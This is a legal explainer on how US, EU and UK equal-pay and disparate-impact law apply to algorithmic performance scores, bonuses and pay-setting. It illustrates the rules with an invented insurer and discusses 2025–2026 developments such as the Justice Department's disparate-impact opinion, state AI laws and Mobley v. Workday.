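Title VII is more demanding in other ways. A worker who alleges disparate treatment must prove intent. Before suing, she must also file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days. The Equal Pay Act lets her go straight to court. Many workers therefore sue under both statutes.

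Disparate impact is the harder problem. Title VII's Bennett Amendment permits sex-based pay differences that the Equal Pay Act authorizes. *Gunther* held that the amendment brings that Act's four defences into Title VII. The Court noted that this could change how workers may challenge pay practices with a disproportionate effect, but left the question open. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an age-discrimination case, the Court remarked that the Equal Pay Act bars recovery if the pay difference rests on any factor other than sex, reasonable or not.

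If a court follows that remark, women at Marlow could show an impact ratio of 0.73 for the bonus and still lose, because a gender-blind score would count as a factor other than sex and Marlow would not need to prove business necessity. They would have a better case if Marlow also used the score for promotions, since the clause covers only pay. Title VII separately protects genuine merit systems if the employer does not intend them to discriminate. Disparate impact tests can therefore still help an employer find a problem, but as of December 2026 a worker cannot count on them to win a case about bonuses alone.

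### Opaque pay systems in Europe

The EU treaties require equal pay for equal work or work of equal value, and bonuses count as pay. The Court of Justice's most relevant decision for scoring, *Danfoss* (1989), long predates employers' use of machine learning.

Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, gave everyone in a pay grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Workers knew what they earned but not how the company calculated it. Their union showed that, among 157 employees, men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

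This rule exists because a worker who can't see how the criteria work can't show which of them hurt her. Without it, the employer would gain from its own secrecy. The same applies to a vendor's model that neither the staff nor the employer can inspect.

The Court then held that an employer could pay more for seniority without special justification. An employer could also pay more for training, or for adaptability to varying hours and places of work, if it showed that these mattered for the worker's tasks. The Court thought it inconceivable that women's work would generally be of lower quality, so a quality criterion that systematically produced lower pay for women must have been misapplied.

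This comes close to a rule that a score for quality may not have a lasting gender gap. That is too strong if it means that men and women at every firm do equally good work, because women at a particular firm may have less experience and make more mistakes as a result. It makes more sense as a rule about how to interpret a gap. Ratings are often biased, so a European employer whose quality score favours men should first suspect that the score is wrong.

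Piece rates are easier for employers to defend. In *Royal Copenhagen* (1995), a case about a Danish ceramics maker, the Court held that a difference in average earnings was not enough by itself to suggest discrimination, because it could result from differences in individual output. The burden of proof could still shift to the employer if nobody could tell what had determined the variable part of the pay.

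In *Brunnhofer* (2001), an Austrian bank hired a woman on a lower monthly supplement than a man in the same pay group and later argued that he did better work. The Court held that an employer may not justify a pay difference that began on appointment by pointing to performance it could assess only afterwards. Someone's actual work can affect their later pay, but a score predicting that a new employee will do less well is a poor reason to pay her less from the start.

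In *Lewen v Denda* (1999), a case about a Christmas bonus in Germany, the Court held that an employer may not reduce a bonus because of time on statutory maternity leave, but may reduce a bonus for past work in proportion to time on parental leave. A score that subtracts 0.5 points for any long leave does not distinguish between the two, so a European employer would need to at least exclude maternity leave from that feature.

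### The Pay Transparency Directive

Directive 2023/970 turns the idea behind *Danfoss* into detailed duties. Employers must use objective, gender-neutral criteria for pay and make them easily accessible to their workers. Workers can ask for their own pay level and the average levels for women and men doing the same work or work of equal value. Under *Danfoss*, a worker needed figures showing a pay gap before the employer had to prove that it did not discriminate. Under the directive, the employer must prove this if it fails to meet its transparency duties, even without such figures, unless the failure was clearly unintentional and minor.

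The reporting duties depend on size.

| Number of workers | First report due | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | June 7, 2027 | Every year |
| 150 to 249 | June 7, 2027 | Every three years |
| 100 to 149 | June 7, 2031 | Every three years |
| Under 100 | No EU duty | National law may require reports |

The reports must include the gender gap in bonuses and other variable pay, and the shares of women and men who receive such pay. An employer must also carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if women's and men's average pay differs by at least 5% in any category of worker, objective and gender-neutral criteria do not justify the difference, and the employer has not corrected it within six months.

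A biased bonus can easily leave the pay gap under that threshold. Suppose a European Marlow pays a base salary of €40,000 plus a bonus of €1,000 per point. If men score 3.5 on average and women 3.3, men earn an average of €43,500 and women €43,300. Women's bonuses are almost 6% lower, but their total pay is less than 0.5% lower. The published figures for variable pay would show the gap, so they are a better place for workers to look than the 5% test.

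Member states had until June 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and progress has been uneven. The Dutch government, for example, announced in 2025 that it would miss the deadline and aim for January 2027. Employers with staff in several countries must therefore check each country's rules. Workers in countries that missed the deadline can still rely directly on the treaty's equal-pay rule, even against a private employer, and *Danfoss* still applies.

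### Britain and the call centres

The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Equality Act 2010 covers equal pay. A woman compares herself with a man who does like work, work that a job evaluation has rated as equivalent, or work of equal value. If his contract is better in some respect, the law improves hers to match unless the employer proves that a "material factor" other than sex explains the difference. If that factor puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must also show that relying on it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The House of Lords held in *Glasgow City Council v Marshall* (2000) that an employer need not justify a genuine reason untainted by sex, even a poor one. These rules cover contractual bonuses, while purely discretionary ones fall under the Act's general ban on sex discrimination.

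Each year, employers with at least 250 staff must also publish the gap between men's and women's average bonuses and the share of each sex that received a bonus.

In UK call centres, pay can depend heavily on a score that staff do not understand. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025. Among agents in telecoms and finance, 81.3% had their voices constantly recorded. This monitoring typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software tries to judge the emotional tone of a call. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software can score all of them. Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived.

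Managers and developers usually told staff that the software analysed only the technical content of calls. Pannini and Benassi interviewed union representatives at eight call centres, and many of them doubted this claim and suspected that accents or neurodivergent speech could lower a score. The figure of up to 40% of variable pay also came from these interviews, not the survey, so it indicates what can happen at some employers and is not an average.

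None of this shows that the scores favour men or women. But a woman who found that women at her call centre earned smaller bonuses would have a case like *Danfoss*. Her employer would have to explain the difference, which a manager who does not understand the scoring could not do. In many of these workplaces, employers consulted staff representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, so staff often have little say in that decision.

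### A pay gap under a gender-blind formula

Even a transparent formula that ignores gender can pay women less. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States between 2015 and 2017. Uber then paid drivers by a formula based on the time and distance of each trip, with higher rates when demand was high. Men earned about 7% more per hour than women.

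Cook and colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, attributed the whole pay gap between men and women to three things. Men drove about 2% faster, which explained roughly half of it. Men had also completed more trips, and drivers with more than 2,500 trips earned 14% more per hour than those with fewer than 100, because they had learned where and when to drive. The rest of the gap came from where people drove, which depended largely on where they lived. The study found no sign that discrimination by passengers contributed.

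When an employer scores output per hour, a gap can remain even after it has removed gender, rater bias and differences in hours. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on what causes it. Paying for experience is easy to defend, since experienced drivers complete more trips in the same time. Paying for speed is harder to defend if the employer would prefer its staff to drive carefully. Uber's formula rewarded speed as a side effect of paying by the trip, and a label such as claims closed per hour could reward haste in the same way. Such pay would probably fall under the US Equal Pay Act's defence for quantity of production, but the Act protects only employees, and US platforms generally treat their drivers as independent contractors.

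Sellers (2026), in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, reports that Uber has since changed how it pays drivers, introducing upfront algorithmic pricing in the United States from mid-2022. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School analysed about 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers, who had once kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar that passengers paid. By 2026, drivers in many US cities were getting less than half. In Britain, Oxford researchers studied 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers and found that drivers earned less per minute on trips with higher fares. These findings don't compare men and women, and three drivers are a small sample. But the 7% gap arose under a formula that Uber no longer uses, so it may not be the same under the new one.

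### Choosing a pay scheme for each worker

An employer could also use workers' characteristics to choose how to pay them. Opitz, Sliwka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Algorithmic Assignment of Incentive Schemes*, using two experiments with about 12,000 people on Amazon MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Participants pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and earned one point for each pair.

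In the first experiment, 6,065 people answered a survey and then worked under a randomly chosen scheme. The survey covered age, gender, education, personality, and preferences such as altruism, competitiveness and attitude to risk. Opitz and colleagues used the results to train random forests to predict which scheme would make each person work hardest. The version they went on to use chose among three schemes:

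- a $1 bonus that the worker lost by scoring under 2,000 points
- a payment of two cents for each percent of earlier participants whom the worker beat
- three cents per 100 points, plus two cents to the charity Doctors Without Borders

The second experiment, with 6,378 people, compared this targeting with giving everyone the scheme that had worked best on average, a bonus that workers could lose. That scheme raised performance by 23.9% over a fixed wage, while targeting raised it by 29.3%.

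The extra gain came almost entirely from people who had taken part in the first experiment. Targeting beat the best single scheme by about 10% among them, but by only 1.6% among new workers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opitz and colleagues found that targeting did work for new workers who gave consistent survey answers and seemed likely to stay on the platform, so careless answers may have been part of the problem. The method may therefore do little for an employer's recent hires. The task was also just ten minutes of pressing keys, which is very different from a year of handling claims.

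Gender was one of the inputs, although age and altruism were more consistently among the most useful. A worker who scores exactly 2,000 points earns $1.00 under the first scheme but only $0.60 under the third, with another $0.40 going to charity. In an ordinary job, if changing a worker's recorded gender would move her from one scheme to the other, her employer would be setting her pay by sex. That is disparate treatment under Title VII, and under *Manhart* the employer can't justify it by arguing that women on average respond better to the lower-paying scheme.

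The Equal Pay Act would probably forbid it too. Each scheme pays for output, but an employer that chooses a worker's scheme by sex pays men and women at different rates for the same output. In *Bence v. Detroit Health Corp.* (1983), a chain of health spas paid women a lower commission rate than men because women had more memberships to sell, and total earnings were about equal. A federal appeals court still found a violation, because the Act requires equal rates of pay.

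European law is at least as strict. In *Barber* (1990), the Court of Justice held that equal pay applies to each element of pay, not just to the total. The House of Lords had taken the same approach in *Hayward v Cammell Laird* (1988), where a shipyard cook won the same basic pay as male craftsmen although some of her other terms were better than theirs. An employer therefore can't defend a worse bonus scheme for women by giving them better terms elsewhere.

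Dropping gender from the inputs would end its direct use, but altruism or competitiveness could still act as a proxy for it. Age, another input, is also a protected attribute in many places. Letting workers choose their own pay scheme avoids both problems, though it may not close the gap between men and women. *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?* (Niederle and Vesterlund, 2007) reports an experiment in which 73% of men but 35% of women chose to be paid by tournament, although they had performed equally well.

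### Laws on wages set from personal data

US legislators introduced bills that would directly restrict individual pay-setting in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois in 2025, and in New York and Maryland in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Colorado's bill passed both houses in May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026) says the bill targeted algorithms that use "surveillance data" to set an individual worker's wage, including anything observed or inferred about personal characteristics, behaviour or biometrics. An employer could still set individual wages if it used only data directly related to seniority or the worker's tasks, told workers what data it used and how, and let them challenge the data. Under these conditions, an employer could probably have used claims closed per hour, but not whether a worker's health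 plan covers a spouse.

Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on June 2, 2026. It also covered consumer prices, and his objections centred on those. He warned that it could punish lower prices as well as higher ones, according to *Colorado Governor Vetoes Overly Broad Algorithmic Pricing and Wage Setting Bill* (Kim, Tonsager and colleagues, 2026). *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (Route Fifty, 2026) quotes him as fearing that many Coloradans would lose discounts. Neither account mentions an objection to the wage rules, so a bill limited to wages might fare better. Maryland and Connecticut enacted bans in 2026, but these concern the use of shoppers' data to set prices, according to *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC.

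California's bill became law, but without its pay provision. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) describes the February 2026 version, which would have barred employers from using individual workers' data to set pay unless the data related directly to their tasks or the differences in pay reflected the cost of the work. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), has no such rule. From July 1, 2027, it will forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Employers may still base a bonus solely on a score, as long as this breaks no other law.

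One part of the new law does apply to gender and marital status. It bars employers from using an automated decision system to infer a worker's protected status, and California's list includes both sex and marital status. A leakage test attempts this kind of inference, since it checks whether the other features predict gender. The test is probably still lawful if it never affects anyone's score or pay, because the law covers only systems that assist or replace human decisions and materially affect people. But an employer should not share the test's predictions with its managers.

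Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that Newsom signed a ban on using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states. Depending on how courts read it, the ban could limit the kind of sentiment scores UK call centres use.

U.S. Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib introduced the *Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act of 2025* in July 2025. It would forbid automated systems that use surveillance data or personal information to set or inform individual wages, according to PolicySoup's summary of the bill. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026.

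Equal-pay law already limits the use of personal data to predict the lowest wage a worker will accept. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), a company paid its male night inspectors more than its female day inspectors, a difference that arose because men would not work for the low wages women accepted. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company could not pay women less for equal work on that ground. If a model predicts that women, or married women, will stay for a smaller bonus, an employer that acts on the prediction is taking advantage of the same willingness to accept less.

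## How is disparate-impact law applied in the United States in 2026?

Disparate-impact law is still in force, but as of December 2026 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. Title VII still forbids employers to base promotions on a score that disproportionately harms women unless they can justify using it. Workers can still sue, but they can no longer expect the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to take up their cases, and the Justice Department argues that the law covers far fewer practices than courts have held. Several states have instead strengthened their protections against disparate impact, and some of them protect marital status, which Title VII does not.

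### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the order requires all agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. It also required the Justice Department and the EEOC's chair to review their open cases and stop enforcement that relied on disparate impact.

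Madison's fire department and Philadelphia's transit authority both successfully defended fitness tests that had a disparate impact on women. The order overstates how hard such a defense is for employers. It says, in a passage quoted in a Justice Department press release, that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when outcomes differ between races, sexes or similar groups.

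An executive order can direct agencies but can't amend a statute. The EEOC has nevertheless stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). On June 4, 2026, the agency also issued a national enforcement plan that formally makes intentional discrimination its top priority.

A worker can still sue if the EEOC declines to act on her charge, but she has to do without its investigation. The EEOC can demand an employer's records while it looks into a charge, whereas a worker usually has to file a lawsuit and survive a motion to dismiss before she sees them. Access to records matters more for a performance score than for most practices. Anyone can see that a job requires a diploma, but a claims handler at Marlow, the invented insurer, can't see the formula's weights or her colleagues'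 scores.

### The Justice Department's opinion

In February 2026, EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. On June 9, the office answered that they are not. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), starts from employers' incentives. Nearly every job requirement affects one group more than another, so an employer that can be liable for any such difference has a reason to watch its results by race and adjust its decisions until the results seem safe from liability. New Haven did something similar when it threw out the firefighters' exam results at issue in the *Ricci* case.

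The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race and from evading that rule by pressing private employers to discriminate instead. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes from this that liability for unequal results alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent, is unconstitutional.

The office proposes reading Congress's provisions in a way that avoids a constitutional problem, as lawyers often prefer to do, and does not conclude that the provisions are void. On this reading, a disparity is only evidence of possible intentional discrimination, and a practice is unlawful only if it reflects "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office borrowed much of this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Voting Rights Act similarly.

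The new reading would change each stage of a lawsuit:

- The employer could prove business necessity by showing that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. The opinion also presumes that employment practices are job-related.
- The worker would have to identify the specific practice that caused the gap, with supporting facts, from her first complaint onwards.
- The worker would have to prove that an alternative would reduce the disparity and serve the employer equally well, counting its cost. If the cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, that would not be enough.

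Suppose Marlow promotes handlers by a score that counts evening hours, and fewer women than men reach the cut-off. Under the 1991 statute, Marlow has to prove that evening hours are related to the senior job and consistent with business necessity. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, Marlow could probably win by pointing out that an insurer needs staff in the evening.

The women might propose a better label, such as blind grades of closed claims in place of managers' ratings. But grading costs money, and Marlow could dispute how well the grades predict success in a senior post, so this alternative would probably fail. Almost any score has a plausible business purpose, so under this reading very few would be unlawful.

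### The critics' replies

The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) replies that the law has only ever banned disparities that an employer can't justify. An employer whose results show a gap between groups therefore doesn't need a quota, because it can keep the practice that caused the gap if it is job-related, or replace it if it isn't.

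Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, discusses disparate-impact law and AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the law is one of the few legal incentives for employers and developers to check that an automated system measures what a job requires. Without the law, an employer may never find out that its software rejects capable people for irrelevant reasons.

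Her example from outside AI is a settlement that the EEOC won in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the test would have been presumed to be job-related, so the company might not have needed any evidence.

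*Ricci* shows that the incentive that worries the Office of Legal Counsel is real, but also that the law already punishes employers that respond to it by discriminating. Section 703(l) separately forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. The lawful responses left to employers are mostly the ones Burrows wants, such as dropping a feature that has nothing to do with the work. The Office of Legal Counsel correctly answers that the incentive exists even when an employer would not have been liable, but this is a weaker objection than the claim that the law requires discrimination.

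The opinion also fits poorly with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though it accepted that the company had not intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts make the decision less surprising, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not only with motives.

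In 1991 Congress wrote the test into the statute without mentioning intent, and it required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related. That word is hard to reconcile with a presumption that practices are job-related. The National Women's Law Center also objects that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion relies on *Wards Cove*, which Congress was responding to in 1991, and on *Callais*, a voting case. The Office has a fair answer on *Wards Cove*, since Congress reversed its rule on the burden of proof but kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a particular practice.

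The critics' reading of the statute is better, but it is less certain that they would win in the Supreme Court. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci* that disparate impact and equal protection would eventually come into conflict, and the Court said in a 2015 housing case that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

### What the opinion would mean for sex

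The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is almost entirely about race, as the legal blog Religion Clause pointed out in *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). The blog also noted that the same rules cover religion. The opinion mentions sex only briefly. The office quotes Scalia's description of Title VII as having become an engine of "racism and sexism", cites an appeals court that applied *Ricci* to sex, and insists that men as well as women can bring disparate-impact claims.

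The gap matters because the Constitution treats race and sex differently. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and narrowly tailored means. They apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex, although the government still needs a very persuasive justification. The Office of Legal Counsel left age discrimination out of its opinion, reasoning that age is not a "suspect class" and so does not raise the same problems. Sex falls between race and age, so the constitutional argument should be weaker for sex than for race.

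Title VII uses the same words for race and sex. The office's three changes are interpretations of those words, so an agency that adopts them will presumably apply them to sex too. If a court accepted the constitutional argument only for race, it would have to decide whether one sentence of the statute can set a lower standard for race than for sex.

The Supreme Court applied disparate impact to sex in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, when it struck down Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. Together these minimums excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. Alabama argued that they were related to strength but offered no evidence, and the Court said the state could have tested strength directly. Alabama would have had a much better chance under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, because a minimum weight for prison guards is not irrational.

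### Whom the opinion binds

Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the opinion binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all of them, while the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only on the EEOC, which asked for it. Other agencies are following it anyway. In July 2026, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, cited the opinion when it removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its rules.

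The opinion does not bind courts. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's view. The National Women's Law Center notes that in March 2026 a federal court in California rejected another of the office's opinions, on how Congress funds the consumer finance regulator.

Relying on the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is risky for a private employer. Title VII gives employers a defence if they relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC, but that defence doesn't cover opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that former EEOC leaders have also called the opinion a risk to employers.

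### The Uniform Guidelines and the workforce reports

The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule and the standards for validation studies, are close to repeal. The Office of Legal Counsel called them unlawful. It complained that they require employers to document 19 to 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study, and that this is far more than the statute demands.

The EEOC's regulatory agenda, published in summer 2026, projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027 (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). The agency treats this part of the Guidelines as an interpretation and has not asked for public comment on withdrawing it. On October 16, the EEOC and the Justice Department each sent the White House a rule rescinding the Guidelines for review. The government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* listed both rules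 as still pending on October 22. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the withdrawal as close, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

The EEOC also plans to repeal the Guidelines' record-keeping rules, but through a separate process in which it must first propose the repeal and take comments. On June 24, 2026, the White House office that reviews paperwork approved the existing requirements without change until June 30, 2029, as the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) reported. For now, Marlow must keep records that show how its selection procedures affect men and women.

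Repealing the Guidelines would hurt some employers. The National Law Review points out that employers could still be liable under Title VII but would no longer have the government's guidance on how to prove that a test is valid. An employer that followed the Guidelines could show a court that it had done what the agencies asked. Judges may go on using the same standards, since many come from earlier cases and from research on testing, so an employer that destroys its validation studies could lose evidence it needs to defend itself.

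The EEOC also wants to end the annual reports in which employers count their workers by sex and race. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers have had to file one of these reports, the EEO-1, which breaks the counts down by broad job category. On July 21, 2026, the commission voted two to one to propose abolishing it and similar forms for unions, schools, and state and local governments.

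In its proposal, the EEOC (2026) argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to improve their figures, and that collecting data from every large employer, without any allegation against it, may be unconstitutional. The agency had earlier estimated that the reports take employers 5.2 million hours and cost them about $273 million a year. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the EEOC has used the data to set its priorities and inform some investigations. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the proposal and said it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers.

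Comments closed on August 24, and the October list of rules under White House review did not include a final version. Employers may therefore still have a duty to report.

The proposal would do limited harm to workers who complain about a performance score. The EEO-1 report does not record scores, bonuses or marital status, and the EEOC stopped collecting pay data with it several years ago. The report could show that few of an insurer's managers are women, but not whether a score had kept women from promotion. Under the proposal, the EEOC could still request an employer's records when it investigates a charge.

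### What the states require

State agencies and courts can continue to enforce their own discrimination laws. The executive order directed the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules. Title VII generally overrides a state law only if that law requires something Title VII forbids, so the federal government would probably have to argue that these rules force employers to discriminate. That argument is close to the Office of Legal Counsel's and has the same weakness, because a state law that lets an employer justify a disparity does not force it to favour anyone.

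New York added disparate-impact claims to its Human Rights Law in December 2025. The statute covers pay and other terms of employment, whether a person or a model makes the decision, and it protects marital status. A married handler in New York could therefore challenge a score that disadvantages married staff in general, which she could not do under Title VII.

Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as promotion, discipline and the terms of employment. Employers must also tell workers that they use AI for these purposes, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. This definition probably covers Marlow's fitted model but not a fixed rule that deducts a point for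 each late arrival. A worker could still challenge the fixed rule under the state's general discrimination law.

California's civil-rights rules, in force since October 1, 2025, apply to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they can cover a simple points system as well as a model. Employers must keep the data from such systems for four years. When a worker brings a claim, an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, is relevant evidence. Marlow therefore has a practical reason to test for leakage and disparate impact and to act on the results, because a worker could use a gap that Marlow found and ignored as evidence against it. SB 947's ban on discipline and dismissal based solely on an automated system will take effect in July 2027.

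Colorado has moved away from regulating outcomes. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers to take reasonable care to protect workers from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it in 2026 with a law that relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions and letting them correct data and ask for human review. Connecticut's SB 5, also from 2026, relies mostly on disclosure too, and it appears to prevent employers from using automation as a defence to a discrimination claim. These notices would help a handler find out that a score affected her promotion, but she would still need a discrimination law to challenge the gap between men and women.

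Texas's AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Marlow's accidental gender penalty would probably not violate this law unless Marlow had found the penalty and kept it on purpose. Workers in Texas can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and the state's older employment law.

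| State law | Does it cover evaluation or pay? | Does it cover marital status? | When does it take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: Human Rights Law amendment | Both, with or without AI | Yes | December 2025 |
| Illinois: AI amendment to the Human Rights Act | AI used for promotion, discipline or terms of employment, which should include pay | Yes | January 1, 2026 |
| California: rules on automated decision systems | Both | Yes | October 1, 2025 |
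| California: SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal, but not bonuses | Yes, in its ban on inferring protected status | July 1, 2027 |
| Colorado: replacement AI law | Employment decisions; a score probably counts if it materially influences one | Only through the state's general discrimination law | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut: SB 5 | Employment decisions; pay probably counts as one | Only through the state's general discrimination law | In stages, apparently from October 2026 |
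| Texas: AI law | Any use, but only with intent to discriminate | Not on its list of protected attributes | January 1, 2026 |

Colorado's date has already moved twice, and an employer in Colorado or Connecticut should check the enacted text before relying on the entries above. An employer with staff in several states could meet California's and New York's standards everywhere, which would cover most of the other states' discrimination requirements, but it would still have to send the notices each state requires.

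### Mobley v. Workday

With federal agencies no longer pursuing disparate-impact cases, private lawsuits will do more to settle how the law applies to software. The best-known is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal trial court in California. It concerns hiring, not performance scores, and as of December 2026 the court has not found that Workday or its software discriminated against anyone.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

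Workday replied that it only supplied software and was not the applicants' employer. Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent because, according to the complaint, employers had delegated to its software the task of deciding which applicants to reject, which they would traditionally do themselves. She distinguished this from a spreadsheet or an email program, which takes no part in the decision. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. The EEOC, then under Burrows, had filed a brief supporting Mobley's right to sue.

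The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells performance scores. If Marlow's software automatically chose whom to promote, its vendor would be in a similar position to Workday. If a manager read the score and then decided, the vendor could argue more convincingly that Marlow had delegated nothing. Marlow could be liable either way. Lin's decision does not bind other courts, and it came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

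In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group of applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, since Workday said in court papers that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. The age claim rests on the federal age-discrimination statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not address.

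The plaintiffs added a claim of sex discrimination against Workday in 2026. Workday could respond with the Office of Legal Counsel's arguments about business necessity and causation, and the court would have to decide for itself whether Title VII supports them.

The court has also ruled on whether gaps in employment can act as a proxy for disability. The theory is that software that marks down gaps will lower the scores of people who stopped working for medical treatment, even if it has no information about their health. Women who stopped work to care for children could make a similar argument, as could handlers at Marlow whose scores fall because they took long leave.

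But people also have gaps because they studied, lost a job or looked after a parent. A plaintiff who relies on this theory has to show that the software used gaps and that this hurt her group. A ruling about disability does not settle either point for a claim about sex. The court has set a hearing in the case for March 2027.

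## What do EU and UK law require of automated performance evaluation?

In the EU and Britain, an employer whose score puts women at a disadvantage must justify the score, even if nobody intended harm. This rule is decades old and covers simple points systems as well as trained models. Newer data protection and AI laws add duties to involve people in decisions, explain scores and check models for bias. But as of December 2026, these laws cover only some scores, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's main rules on systems that evaluate workers.

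### When a neutral score discriminates

The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral criterion or practice that would put people of one sex at "a particular disadvantage" compared with the other, unless the employer can justify it by a legitimate aim pursued by "appropriate and necessary" means. The test applies to pay, promotion and other working conditions.

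Suppose that Marlow, the invented insurer, is in the EU and counts evening hours in its score. It pays a bonus to 60 of its 200 men and 44 of its 200 women. EU law has no four-fifths rule for deciding whether this gap is large enough to suggest indirect discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought this difference did not look large enough, but said a smaller one could count if it persisted for years. Marlow's ratio is 0.73, so its female handlers would have a better case, especially if the gap appeared again the next year.

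Figures are not always needed to show that a requirement disadvantages women. In *Dobson v North Cumbria* (2021), a community nurse challenged a requirement to work flexibly, including at weekends. Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal held that tribunals should take it as a known fact that childcare makes it harder for women than for men to work certain hours. A woman at a British equivalent of Marlow could make the same argument about evenings.

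Marlow would then have to justify counting evening hours. Settling urgent claims on the day they arrive is a legitimate aim, and rewarding evening work may well serve it. But if Marlow could reward quick handling of urgent claims directly, it would be hard to show that counting hours is necessary. In Europe the employer also has to prove that no less discriminatory measure would achieve the aim, whereas in the United States the worker has to prove that one exists. The Court of Justice held in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about job-sharers in the Irish civil service, that an employer can't rely on cost alone as a justification. Marlow therefore could not refuse to replace managers' ratings with blind grades just because grading costs money.

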